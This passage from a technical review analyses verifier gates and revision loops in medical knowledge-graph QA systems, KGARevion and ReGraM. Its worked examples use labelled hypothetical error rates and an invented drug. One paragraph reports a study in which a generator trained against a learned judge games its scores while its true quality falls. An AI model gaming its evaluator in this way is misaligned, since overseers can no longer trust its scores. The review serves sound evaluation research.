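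Another problem in KGARevion is that Su and colleagues tell the model in their prompt that the order of head and tail doesn't matter, but a TransE score depends on it. A correct fact gets a lower score if the model writes it in the wrong order. In the two-number example, (type 2 diabetes, treats, metformin) scores −6.3 and its reverse scores 0.

*Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar design, with fixed graph embeddings placed before the text. In its comparison of existing methods, rotation captured the structure of the graph best. This supports Lee and colleagues' choice of RotatE, although they do not report testing it against TransE within ReGraM.

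ReGraM's reviewer gives each triplet a score, and the system accepts the triplet if the score is 0.5 or more.

### Where the false training examples come from

Training a reviewer requires false triplets, but a knowledge graph stores only facts that its makers took to be true. When describing its reviewer, neither team explains how it made the false triplets, so a reader would have to look in the code.

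Neither team reports how often its reviewer is right. Su and colleagues trained theirs on 80% of PrimeKG and tested it on the other 20% to compare LoRA ranks and batch sizes, but they do not give the resulting accuracy. Both papers report how the reviewer changes the accuracy of final answers, which also depends on every other part of the system.

The usual way to make a false triplet is to take a true one and replace its head or tail with a random entity. Of PrimeKG's 129,375 entities, 17,080 are diseases. If "type 2 diabetes" in (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes) is replaced at random, the new tail is not a disease in 87% of cases, but something else such as a gene or a body part. A classifier could reject all of these triplets by learning that drugs treat diseases. On a test with equal numbers of true and false "treats" triplets, a classifier that used only this rule would score about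 93%.

The false triplets that a language model proposes are harder to spot than those made by random replacement, because they usually have the right kinds of entities. In ReGraM, both entities also come from the same region, so they tend to be medically related. Random replacement would turn type 2 diabetes into chronic kidney disease only about once in 129,000 attempts. A reviewer trained on random replacements could therefore score very well on its own test even though its training included few errors like those that occur in use. Developers can get harder examples by replacing a disease with a related one, or by collecting false triplets that a model has proposed.

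Random replacement can also produce a true fact that is missing from the graph. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2020) discuss this problem for evaluation in *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models*. Because graphs are incomplete, researchers have to test classifiers on sampled false triplets, but a missing triplet is not necessarily false. In training, such mistakes teach the reviewer to reject true facts that are missing from the graph, which are the facts the model is supposed to supply.

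### What a gate does to 100 statements

Measured error rates are not available, so this example uses assumed ones to illustrate how the classifier behaves. Suppose the language model proposes 100 statements, 70 true and 30 false, and the classifier accepts 90% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones.

The reviewer then accepts 63 true statements and 6 false ones, 69 in all, so the share of false statements falls from 30% to 8.7%. It also rejects 7 true statements, which the answer loses unless revision restores them.

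An answer usually needs several statements. If it uses five accepted ones and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − (63/69)⁵, or about 37%, compared with 83% without the gate.

The results change when the model that proposes the statements gets better and the reviewer stays the same:

| False statements per 100 | Accepted | False among the accepted | Rejected | True among the rejected |
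|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69 | 6 (8.7%) | 31 | 7 (22.6%) |
| 10 | 83 | 2 (2.4%) | 17 | 9 (52.9%) |
| 2 | 88.6 | 0.4 (0.5%) | 11.4 | 9.8 (86.0%) |

With 10 false statements instead of 30, the accepted statements are more reliable, but more than half of the rejected ones are true. The reviewer's error rates are the same, but it now has more true statements to reject by mistake and fewer false ones to catch. At these rates, most rejections are mistakes whenever fewer than one statement in nine is false.

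A better generator therefore makes each rejection less trustworthy. A reviewer that was useful with a weak model may, with a strong one, mostly send back correct statements for rewriting. The gains from the full KGARevion system fit this pattern. Su and colleagues report average improvements of 7% with Llama-3.1-8B and 2% with GPT-4-Turbo, although a stronger model also has less room to improve.

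*Variation in Verification* (2025) found in its experiments that verifiers caught a smaller share of the errors as the generator became stronger. The table assumes that this share stays the same. Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts 40% of the better model's false statements, rather than 20%. Then 4 of the 10 false statements pass, and 4.7% of the accepted statements are false instead of 2.4%. Rejections also become less reliable, since 9 of the 15 rejected statements are true.

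### Moving the threshold

ReGraM's reviewer produces a score, so its developers can choose how strict to make it. This table uses invented numbers for the same 70 true and 30 false statements. The 0.5 row has the rates used above.

| Accept at a score of | True accepted | False accepted | False among all accepted | True rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or more | 67 | 12 | 15.2% | 3 |
| 0.5 or more | 63 | 6 | 8.7% | 7 |
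| 0.7 or more | 53 | 3 | 5.4% | 17 |
| 0.9 or more | 35 | 1 | 2.8% | 35 |

A higher threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the classifier reject five more false statements, but also 28 more true ones. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier.

Where the threshold should be depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability that a statement is true. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the harm of a false acceptance, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p times the harm of a false rejection. Accepting is better when:

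> p > harm of false acceptance ÷ (harm of false acceptance + harm of false rejection)

The threshold should be 0.5 if a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally harmful, and 0.9 if a false acceptance is nine times as harmful. Lee and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.5, but if the score is a probability, that choice implies that the two errors are equally harmful. This might be reasonable for a vague relation such as "associated with", but it is hard to defend for "treats", where a false triplet could lead a patient to take the wrong drug. A system could use a different threshold for each relation.

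The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and a classifier's scores often aren't. They also depend on the mix of examples in training. Suppose the classifier was trained on equal numbers of true and false triplets, and a score of 0.5 correctly meant a 50% chance of being true in that set. If the triplets proposed in use are like the training examples except that 70% are true, a triplet with that score has a 70% chance of being true. To set a threshold properly, developers need a sample of triplets that the model has proposed, each judged by experts.

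As published, KGARevion's reviewer outputs a word instead of a score, so it has no threshold to adjust. Developers could add a threshold by using the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" as a score.

### When the generator and the reviewer make the same mistakes

The arithmetic so far has used a single rate for all false statements. In practice, a reviewer may catch some kinds of error easily and miss others almost every time. The gate is weakest when the generator tends to make the errors that the reviewer misses.

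ReGraM is at risk of this because its generator and its reviewer both start from Llama-3.1-8B. If Llama's training text repeatedly linked a drug to a disease that it doesn't treat, the generator is likely to propose that link, and the reviewer starts with the same association. LoRA changes only a small part of the model, and if the training triplets don't cover that drug and disease, the reviewer may not learn to reject the link.

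Suppose a reviewer accepts 5% of the false triplets in its developers' test. At that rate in use, it would accept 1.5 of the 30 false statements on average, and 2.3% of the statements it accepted would be false. But suppose 10 of the 30 come from misconceptions that both models share, and the reviewer accepts 8 of these and 1 of the other 20. It then accepts 9 false statements, and 12.5% of the accepted statements are false, more than five times the rate expected from the test. A higher threshold would help little, because the reviewer is likely to give a shared misconception a high score.

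The graph embeddings should reduce this overlap, since they come from PrimeKG and not from Llama's training text, but it is unclear by how much. Su and colleagues also trained a reviewer on another graph, OGB-biokg, and found that KGARevion still performed well. They interpret this as robustness to the choice of graph. The same result would be expected if the reviewer relied mostly on what Llama had learned in training, and the graph would then provide little independent checking. Comparing the reviewer with a copy trained on meaningless embeddings would help distinguish between these explanations.

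The graph can also introduce errors that the generator and reviewer share. ReGraM takes its region from PrimeKG and trains its reviewer on the same graph. If PrimeKG contains an outdated link, the region may include it as evidence, and the reviewer will tend to accept new triplets that agree with it. A reviewer that uses a different base model, or checks a source the generator has not used, would be less likely to repeat the generator's mistakes.

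### Whether checking is easier than generating

A common argument for gates relies on several premises that are each weaker for medical facts than for mathematics. The argument is that checking an answer is easier than producing it, so even a small verifier can catch a language model's errors.

The classifier is based on the idea that checking an answer requires no search. Solving a sudoku means trying many combinations, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this argument for evaluation in general and connects it to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that people similarly recognise a correct answer more easily than they recall it.

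Unlike a sudoku grid, a medical fact doesn't contain everything needed to check it. The sentence "patients can take metformin until their eGFR falls below 20" is wrong because the number should be 30, but a checker can't tell that from the sentence alone. It has to know the limit or look it up, and a model that knew the limit could have written it correctly. Checking is much easier with the prescribing information at hand, so the premise that checking is easier than writing is more convincing for verifiers that read documents than for a reviewer that judges triplets from its parameters. Such a reviewer still benefits from recognition being easier than recall, and from whatever it learned from the graph.

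Experiments provide some evidence that language models are better at checking than at generating. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve difficult, open-ended mathematics problems and then judge each step of their own solutions. Human annotators decided which steps were correct. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had solved correctly. The two shares would have been equal if the models had approved every step, so the models were detecting some of their own errors.

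A model can often recalculate a mathematical step, but it cannot recalculate a drug's side effects. *The Future of Facts* also cites earlier work in which models generated better than they verified, and attributes the difference to the type of task. An advantage in one field may not carry over to another.

Even if checking is easier, a small verifier may not be enough. *Hard2Verify* suggests that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check, but each model in that comparison checked its own work, so the comparison did not test a smaller verifier against a larger generator. *Variation in Verification* compared weak and strong verifiers and found that, with strong generators, the weak ones improved results about as much as the strong ones. This was because both kinds missed more errors, and neither improved the results much. ReGraM doesn't test whether a small verifier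 can check a larger generator, since its reviewer and generator are the same size.

The argument also assumes that a statement that passes the check is reliable. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets out three requirements for this: the verifier's verdicts must reflect whether statements are true, checking must take much less work than generating, and a generator trained to get false statements accepted must not succeed systematically. It argues that such verifiers exist only where there are formal rules, as in computer-checked proofs, running programs and games. Medicine has no equivalent of a proof checker that could confirm that a drug is safe for a patient.

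An imperfect verifier can still help. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulates a verifier picking the best of 4,096 candidates. When the verifier's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the gain was about half that of a perfect verifier. *Rubric Curriculum RL* similarly concludes that, in fields without exact checks, selecting with an approximate verifier raises the expected quality but guarantees nothing about any single output. In the example with 100 statements, the gate multiplied the odds that a statement was true by 4.5. Any gate that accepts true statements at a higher rate than false ones will improve those odds.

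That benefit can disappear if developers train the generator to satisfy the reviewer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which a model trained against a fixed, learned judge kept earning higher scores from that judge, while the true quality of its output rose and then fell. KGARevion and ReGraM do not train their generators this way, but they let a model rewrite a rejected triplet and resubmit it. This puts much weaker pressure on the reviewer than training would, but it gives each false statement more than one chance to pass.

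## Revising rejected facts and checking them again

A gate alone can only remove statements, including the 7 true ones that the reviewer rejected in the earlier example. A revision loop is meant to recover some of this loss. A language model rewrites the rejected statements, and the verifier checks them again.

The loop has five inputs:

- the question
- the statements that the model has proposed
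- a verifier
- a rewriter, meaning a language model with a prompt that asks it to correct a statement
- k, the maximum number of rounds

It runs as follows:

1. The verifier checks each proposed statement. Accepted statements go into the evidence, and rejected ones go on a list.
2. If the list is empty or k rounds have passed, the loop stops and the system goes to step 5.
3. The rewriter produces a new version of each statement on the list.
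4. The verifier checks the new versions. Accepted versions go into the evidence, and rejected ones stay on the list. The system returns to step 2.
5. The system discards everything still on the list, and the model answers from the evidence.

KGARevion and ReGraM both work this way. ReGraM allows two rounds, and Su and colleagues tested KGARevion with one, two and three.

If the list is empty at step 2, the loop has converged, meaning that the verifier no longer rejects any statement. The evidence may still be wrong, because a false statement also leaves the list when the verifier accepts it, and the loop never rechecks accepted statements.

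Chang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Hallucination Mitigation Framework for Large Vision-Language Models*, use a different stopping rule. They rewrite a model's answer about an image until ChatGPT judges that its meaning has stopped changing. If it is still changing at the limit on rounds, they assume that errors are building on one another and return the answer from the first round. They therefore don't trust a version just because it is the latest, but a model that keeps repeating the same mistake will also produce a stable answer.

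### What can happen to a rejected statement

Suppose the verifier rejects the false claim that patients can take metformin until their eGFR falls below 20. The loop can end in five ways:

| Outcome | What the rewriter does | What the woman on metformin learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Changes 20 to 30 | The correct limit |
| Replaced by another error | Changes 20 to 15, and the verifier accepts it | A different wrong limit |
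| Weakened until it passes | Writes that kidney function matters when taking metformin | Something true, but no limit |
| Dropped | Deletes the claim | No limit |
| Still rejected at the limit of rounds | Changes 20 to 25, then to 22 | No limit, because the gate discards the claim |

If the verifier mistakenly rejects a correct statement, that statement goes through the same loop, and rewriting can make it false. A cardiology audit, covered in a later section, measured this kind of harm.

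The easiest way to weaken a triplet is to choose a vaguer relation. For example, the rewriter could change (metformin, treats, chronic kidney disease) to (metformin, associated with, chronic kidney disease). KGARevion's description of "associated with" covers any relationship or correlation, so the new triplet is hard to dispute. But it no longer shows whether the drug helps or harms the kidneys, and the answering model could interpret it either way.

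ReGraM's prompt encourages this kind of change. It tells the rewriter to use only entities from its input, the triplet and the question. If the question names no entity outside the triplet, the rewriter can only change the relation or swap the head and the tail.

KGARevion lets the rewriter introduce new entities, which creates a different risk. In an example from Su and colleagues, the question asks which of four genes fits a description involving another gene, DHDDS. The reviewer rejects (HSPA1A, interactions, DHDDS), and the rewriter changes HSPA1A to HSPA1B. Both genes are answer options, so the revision turns evidence for one option into evidence for another. If the reviewer then accepts a false revision, the result is worse for the answering model than if the system had dropped the triplet.

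KGARevion keeps a proposed triplet without reviewing it if it cannot match both entities to PrimeKG. If the same rule applies to revised triplets, a false revision that names an entity missing from PrimeKG, such as an invented drug, could enter the evidence unchecked.

### What the rewriter is told

A model can do little to correct a rejected statement if the prompt doesn't identify the error. Su and colleagues describe an instruction stating that the triplet is incorrect, but their published prompt leaves this out. It contains the triplet, the question, and instructions to make the triplet correct and helpful or return the original if no change is needed. If the model returns the original, the revision round achieves nothing, because a reviewer that always gives the same verdict on the same triplet would reject it again.

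The ReGraM revision prompt published by Lee and colleagues contains the triplet, the question and the allowed relations. It asks the model to act as a fact-checker but gives no new evidence and no reason for the rejection. The reviewer can't supply a reason because it produces only a score. The model therefore has to guess which part of the triplet is wrong and replace it from the same memory that produced the error.

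An early system for medical questions shows that even a general reason for rejecting a text can help a model revise it. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, had a model write background knowledge for a question and then scored the factuality of that text. If the score was too low, the model received a prompt with the score, a statement that the evidence for the text was weak, and a request to improve it. A similar loop then checked that the answer agreed with the background knowledge.

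Using questions from PubMedQA, Ji and colleagues tried leaving out parts of this feedback. A language model trained on medical text scored each answer 1 if it agreed with a reference, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it contradicted the reference. The table shows the average scores for two models.

| Feedback to the rewriter | Vicuna-7B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.452 | 0.518 |
| A request to refine the text | 0.494 | 0.552 |
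| The type of fault | 0.632 | 0.671 |
| The type of fault and the score | 0.638 | 0.682 |

Telling the model what was wrong with its answer improved the score more than four times as much as just asking for a revision. Human raters found a smaller benefit from the full system. The share of sentences that contradicted the sources or could not be confirmed fell from 8.7% to 7.4% for Vicuna-7B and from 8.1% to 6.3% for ChatGPT. The feedback indicated that the text was weak but included no facts to use instead.

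In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use retrieved text to supply facts. A model builds a small knowledge graph from memory, then chooses a triplet to correct or expand. A program searches Wikipedia and Google with that triplet as the query and gives the model the three best passages. The model can correct the triplet, return it unchanged or add new ones. The system repeats this up to five times, with a different triplet each time.

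The benefit of retrieval depended heavily on the questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for GPT-4, retrieval raised accuracy from 14.1% to 37.1% for Llama-4-Scout and from 24.9% to 43.3% for GPT-4o. On a set of complex web questions, both models gained less than one percentage point, probably because they already knew more of the facts. Finding more of the needed facts did not always improve accuracy. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of needed facts in the SimpleQA graphs rose from 22.6% to 49.4%, but accuracy fell from 25.3% to 23.5%.

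These results are for general questions, and some of the gains came from adding triplets rather than correcting them. The system also has no separate verifier to check revised triplets. In a medical loop, the rewriter and the verifier could both read the current prescribing information, allowing the rewriter to copy the number 30 and the verifier to confirm it.

### The odds for one false statement

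The value of a revision loop depends on how often its revisions are true. This example starts with one false statement and uses the same reviewer as the earlier example, which accepts 90% of true statements and 20% of false ones. It assumes that half of all revisions are true and that each verdict is independent of earlier ones.

On the first check, the statement has a 20% chance of passing and an 80% chance of rejection. The chances for the first revision are then:

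- true and accepted: 80% × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36%
- false and accepted: 80% × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%
- rejected again: the remaining 36%

The second revision splits that 36% in the same proportions, adding 16.2% to the true outcomes and 3.6% to the false ones, and leaving 16.2% rejected. The next table also shows the results if only one revision in ten is true.

| Maximum revisions | Ends true | Ends false | Dropped |
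|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of revisions are true** | | | |
| 0 | 0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 36.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 31.6% | 16.2% |
| No limit | 65.5% | 34.5% | 0% |
| **One revision in ten is true** | | | |
| 0 | 0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 34.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 44.9% | 42.6% |
| No limit | 26.7% | 73.3% | 0% |

When the revisions are good, the loop replaces the false statement with a true one about half the time, but it also accepts more false statements. Two rounds of poor revisions raise the chance that a false statement enters the evidence from 20% to 44.9%.

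Retrying can raise the chance of accepting a false statement because an accepted statement stays in the evidence permanently, while a rejected one is rewritten and checked again until a version passes. That version will usually be true if the rewriter often produces true statements and the verifier is accurate. But if the rewriter lacks the right fact, all its versions may be false, and the loop can then end only when the verifier wrongly accepts one. At a false acceptance rate of 20%, the chance that at least one of three false versions passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. For ten versions it is 89.3%.

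In practice, verdicts are not independent. A reviewer that detects a particular error may reject it every time, so the chance of acceptance would grow more slowly than in this calculation. But the rewriter changes the statement between checks, and the reviewer has to misjudge only one version for a false statement to be accepted.

Capping the number of rounds restricts this search, stops the loop from running forever on a true fact that the reviewer always rejects, and limits the user's wait for an answer.

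Revision can also raise the share of false statements in the evidence. In the whole set of 100 statements, 70 were true. With the gate alone, 63 true and 6 false statements entered the evidence, so 8.7% of the evidence was false. Suppose the system allows up to two revisions of each rejected statement and half of the revisions in each round are true, including revisions of true statements that the reviewer rejected by mistake. The evidence then contains about 83 true and 10.5 false statements, and the false share rises to 11.2%. The chance that an answer using five of these statements includes at least one that is false rises from 37% to 45%.

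Revising rejected facts gives the answer more true facts to use, but each fact is slightly less reliable. To avoid this drop in reliability, revisions must be true at least as often as the original proposals, which are true 70% of the time here. This may be hard, because the rejected statements probably include many that the model knew least about.

### KGARevion with one, two and three rounds

Su and colleagues tested different limits on seven sets of questions. Besides the sets described earlier, they used BioASQ, which has yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and the two easier levels of MedDDx, where the answer options are less alike than in MedDDx-Expert. They scored open-ended questions with the lenient method described earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Llama-3.1-8B.

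| Questions | No revision | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiple choice** | | | | |
| MMLU-Med | 71.6 | 73.4 | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| MedQA | 57.3 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| PubMedQA | 56.8 | 61.9 | 65.6 | 63.8 |
| BioASQ | 74.9 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 74.9 |
| MedDDx-Basic | 39.2 | 48.3 | 39.6 | 46.9 |
| MedDDx-Intermediate | 33.7 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 41.1 |
| MedDDx-Expert | 35.2 | 40.9 | 34.2 | 44.7 |
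| Average | 52.7 | 58.3 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| **Open-ended** | | | | |
| MMLU-Med | 69.5 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| MedQA | 62.6 | 64.4 | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| PubMedQA | 55.6 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 56.2 |
| BioASQ | 73.6 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| MedDDx-Basic | 48.9 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 44.9 |
| MedDDx-Intermediate | 43.6 | 45.4 | 44.6 | 47.0 |
| MedDDx-Expert | 45.1 | 43.7 | 43.2 | 45.1 |
| Average | 57.0 | 57.7 | 57.0 | 57.6 |

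One round of revision improved every multiple-choice score, by 5.7 percentage points on average. On open-ended questions the average gain was only 0.7 points, and two of the seven scores fell. Further rounds did not reliably help in either format.

Su and colleagues conclude that one round is best for multiple-choice questions, but that complex questions, such as those in MedDDx-Expert, benefit from more. They also conclude that open-ended questions typically need more rounds, but the Llama-3.1-8B results give little support for this, since one round gave the highest open-ended average.

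Results for the older Llama-3-8B better support using two rounds on open-ended questions. The model scored highest with two rounds on five of the seven open-ended sets, and its average rose from 56.4% with one round to 58.6% with two, then fell to 56.6% with three. Su and colleagues consider one round best for multiple-choice questions, but Llama-3-8B had its highest average on those with three.

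The swings on MedDDx are hard to explain. On the 483 questions in MedDDx-Basic, adding a second round lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 39.6%, or by about 42 correct answers. A third round recovered most of them. The loop keeps every triplet it has accepted, so a higher limit on rounds should only add evidence. Misleading additions in the second round could explain the fall, but why further additions would reverse it is less clear. Ordinary variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, because the results are averages of three runs that differed by much less than these swings.

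These results do not show which limit on revision rounds is best in general. The gains that Su and colleagues report over other systems were also measured with different limits for different question sets, such as one round for MedDDx-Basic and three for MedDDx-Expert. In practice, developers would have to choose a limit before knowing which one would score best. Lee and colleagues test ReGraM only with a limit of two.

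The results also cover only final answers, so they don't show how many rejected triplets the rewriter fixed, weakened or replaced with other errors. To find out, experts would have to judge a sample of triplets before and after revision.

### Whether models can correct themselves without outside evidence

If a model could reliably find and fix its own errors, a revision loop would need neither a trained reviewer nor a source. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes this ability from revision with outside help, such as search results or feedback from another model. Gains from outside help don't show that a model can recognise its own errors.

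*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early self-checking method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft, answers them and then revises. The model tested was Llama 65B, without search. When asked to list people in a given profession who were born in a given city, it got only about 17% of the names right. When asked about each person separately, it answered correctly about 70% of the time, so it could supply many facts that it had failed to use in the list.

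Checking worked better when the model answered the questions without seeing its draft, because it tended to repeat errors it could see. Questions that asked for a fact also worked better than yes-or-no questions, where the model tended to agree with whatever the question suggested. KGARevion and ReGraM both show the rewriter the rejected triplet, so the rewriter may repeat errors in the same way.

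The method removed correct facts as well as false ones. With the version that worked best on the lists, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. For short biographies, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. On average, each biography lost roughly four unsupported facts and half a supported one. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the model's own knowledge limits how much the method can improve an answer.

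More recent medical results are less encouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three sets of multiple-choice questions, including HeadQA, which comes from Spanish exams for medical specialists. Each model answered a question and then reviewed its own reasoning, revising up to ten times and stopping once its review called for no further changes.

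| Questions | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87.8% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| HeadQA | 91.4% | 90.6% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 70.8% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 69.6% |

The changes are small. The drop on HeadQA is two questions out of 244. Accuracy usually levelled off after a few steps, and GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA moved up and down.

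The main problem was that the models approved their own answers too easily. GPT-4o kept its first answer on more than 85% of the questions in each set. On PubMedQA, it got 146 of 500 answers wrong but revised fewer than 75, so it must have approved at least 72 wrong ones. Both models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at detecting their own errors.

A model's ability to notice errors also differs from its ability to fix them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured the two abilities separately on mathematics problems. Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them when asked to revise, so it sometimes reached the right answer without identifying a mistake. Across the three models tested, better error detection did not predict better correction. The models made worse corrections when they were told where the error was, which suggests that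 more feedback does not always help.

Li also found that GPT-3.5, the weakest model, corrected 26.8% of its errors, compared with 16.7% for the much more accurate DeepSeek. Li explains that strong models make fewer errors, but those errors are harder to correct. This is plausible, but DeepSeek answered 94% of the 500 problems correctly, so it made only about 30 errors and corrected about five of them. The difference could easily be due to chance.

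These results matter for KGARevion and ReGraM because their reviewers learn from the graph, but their rewriters correct facts without outside evidence.

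## What happens when the evidence is missing

A revision loop can correct a false statement only if some part of the system contains the correct fact. For many medical questions, especially those about rare diseases, the graph or document collection contains nothing relevant. The system's rule for handling statements it can't check then determines whether readers lose true facts or receive invented ones.

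### Refuted, not supported, or impossible to check

NGLY1 deficiency is a rare inherited disease that affects the nervous system from early childhood. In a worked example from Lee and colleagues, ReGraM retrieves PrimeKG triplets that link it to developmental regression, cerebral atrophy and alacrima (a lack of tears). Suppose a parent asks about the disease and its treatment, and a model proposes four statements:

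| Statement | What PrimeKG contains | Status | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with the disease produce too many tears | A link between the disease and a lack of tears | Refuted | No |
| Metformin treats the disease | The drug and the disease, but no link between them | Not supported | No known evidence for it |
| GS-100, a gene therapy, is in clinical trials for the disease | No entry for GS-100, which entered trials after 2021 | Cannot be checked | Yes |
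| Neglyzin, an enzyme drug, cures the disease | No entry for Neglyzin | Cannot be checked | No, the drug is invented |

A verifier that can only accept or reject cannot give each of these three situations its own verdict. If it rejects everything it cannot confirm, it deletes the true statement about GS-100, and if it accepts everything it cannot refute, it keeps the false one about Neglyzin. The graph has no entry for either, so distinguishing them requires another source, such as a register of clinical trials.

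When a source lacks a statement, that counts as some evidence against it. How much depends on coverage, the share of the needed facts that the source contains. Suppose that 70% of proposed statements are true, as in the earlier example, and that the source contains no false ones. Then:

> chance that an absent statement is true = 0.7 × (1 − coverage) ÷ [0.7 × (1 − coverage) + 0.3]

With 84% coverage, a statement absent from the evidence has a 27% chance of being true. With 16% coverage, the chance is 66%, hardly lower than before the search. Rejecting absent statements is therefore reasonable in a well-covered field, but in a poorly covered one most of the rejected statements would be true.

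### What different systems do

KGARevion keeps a statement it cannot check, ReGraM answers from the model's memory with a warning, and other systems let the model refuse. Manik and Wang (2026), in *HypothesisMed*, add a label that describes whether a question's answer options are sound. Each policy leaves a way for unchecked statements to reach the reader:

| Policy | When evidence is missing | How an unchecked statement gets through |
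|---|---|---|
| KGARevion | Keeps any triplet with an entity that it cannot match to the graph | The triplet joins the accepted ones, with nothing to distinguish it |
| ReGraM | Answers from memory, starting with "Based on general knowledge" | The final answer can leave out the warning |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The model is confident and wrong, so it doesn't decline |
| HypothesisMed | Labels the options VALID, INCOMPLETE or CONTRADICTED | The system gives an answer whatever the label |

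Su and colleagues call a triplet with an unmatched entity "incomplete knowledge". Keeping such triplets preserves the statement about GS-100, but also the one about Neglyzin. KGARevion then sorts triplets into only two sets, true and false, and puts the unchecked ones in the true set, so the answering model receives them as verified facts. A third set for unchecked triplets would at least let the model mention them with a caveat.

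The rule covers missing entities but not missing links. If both entities are in the graph and the reviewer outputs "False", Su and colleagues class the triplet as "factually wrong", even if the fact is true but missing from the graph. KGARevion therefore treats a claim about an invented drug, which would not be in the graph, more leniently than a claim about a newly discovered use for an existing drug.

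When ReGraM answers from memory, the reviewer doesn't check the answer. ReGraM still uses it as context for later sub-questions, so a guess in the first step can become a premise in the second. It then uses a separate prompt to request a "final, conclusive answer", without telling the model to keep any warnings. In a multiple-choice test, the output is a single letter, so it can't include a warning.

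The warning doesn't appear if the region contains only unhelpful triplets, such as triplets about symptoms when a parent asks how to treat NGLY1 deficiency.

Refusal avoids these problems if the model refuses when it should. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this on MedQA and on AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini remove details needed to answer each question, and separately added an option to abstain. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of options calibrated to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. A larger set indicates greater uncertainty.

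Adding the option to abstain generally raised uncertainty far more than removing the details did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement, and even accurate models often failed to abstain. This suggests that developers should offer an explicit option to abstain, because models may not detect missing information on their own. GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions. The method could not cover OpenAI's reasoning models because it needs probabilities that OpenAI does not release for them.

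Verifiers can also benefit from the option to answer "not sure." *MedHallu* (2025), a benchmark of 10,000 medical questions with hallucinated answers, found that this option improved precision, meaning that a larger share of the answers the models flagged were hallucinated.

A refusal also discards any well-supported parts of an answer. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shao, 2026) instead splits a response into claims and scores each one against the retrieved evidence. The possible outcomes include full, partial and conflict. A parent could then get a well-supported list of symptoms even if the system could not answer the question about treatment.

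### Labels that do not stop an answer

HypothesisMed puts each question to the model three times: once directly, once with step-by-step reasoning, and once with a prompt that also asks for a label and a confidence score. It then selects the most common answer. The label is VALID if the options contain one medically supported best answer, INCOMPLETE if the correct answer seems to be missing, and CONTRADICTED if the options conflict or duplicate one another. The third prompt requires an answer letter even when the model chooses the label INCOMPLETE.

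The labels are too unreliable for developers to withhold every answer not labelled VALID. Manik and Wang took 3,000 questions and made four versions of each: one unchanged, one without the correct option, and two in which the correct option appeared twice. When the correct option was missing, Qwen2.5-7B chose INCOMPLETE in 9.1% of cases and Phi-4-mini in 45.0%. Over all the versions, Qwen2.5-7B's labels were right 30.7% of the time and Phi-4-mini's 41.7%, both below the 50% that a program would score by always answering CONTRADICTED.

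The models also flagged many sound questions. On unmodified MedQA questions, only 43.2% of Qwen's labels and 42.2% of Phi's were VALID, so a gate that required a VALID label would have withheld more than half of the answers. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better.

Manik and Wang also report that, in a test on 10,183 questions, the share of Qwen's wrong answers that counted as confident fell from 99.8% with step-by-step reasoning to 11.5% with HypothesisMed. However, the step-by-step prompt did not ask for a confidence score, and the researchers counted an answer without one as confident. With HypothesisMed, Qwen's average confidence on MedQA was 0.16, although it answered 59.3% of the questions correctly. It gave low confidence to both right and wrong answers, which would make confident errors rare without helping a reader spot the wrong answers.

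### Coverage and consistency in ReGraM

Lee and colleagues report how much of each question domain PrimeKG covers, but not how they calculated it. They also had a language model score how far ReGraM's short answers departed from the reference answers, from 0 (fully consistent) to 100 (completely inconsistent). The last column is recalculated from their scores for the separate question sets.

| Domain | Coverage | Inconsistency | Inconsistency without MedQA |
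|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 83.5% | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Drugs and therapy | 68.1% | 5.1 | 4.2 |
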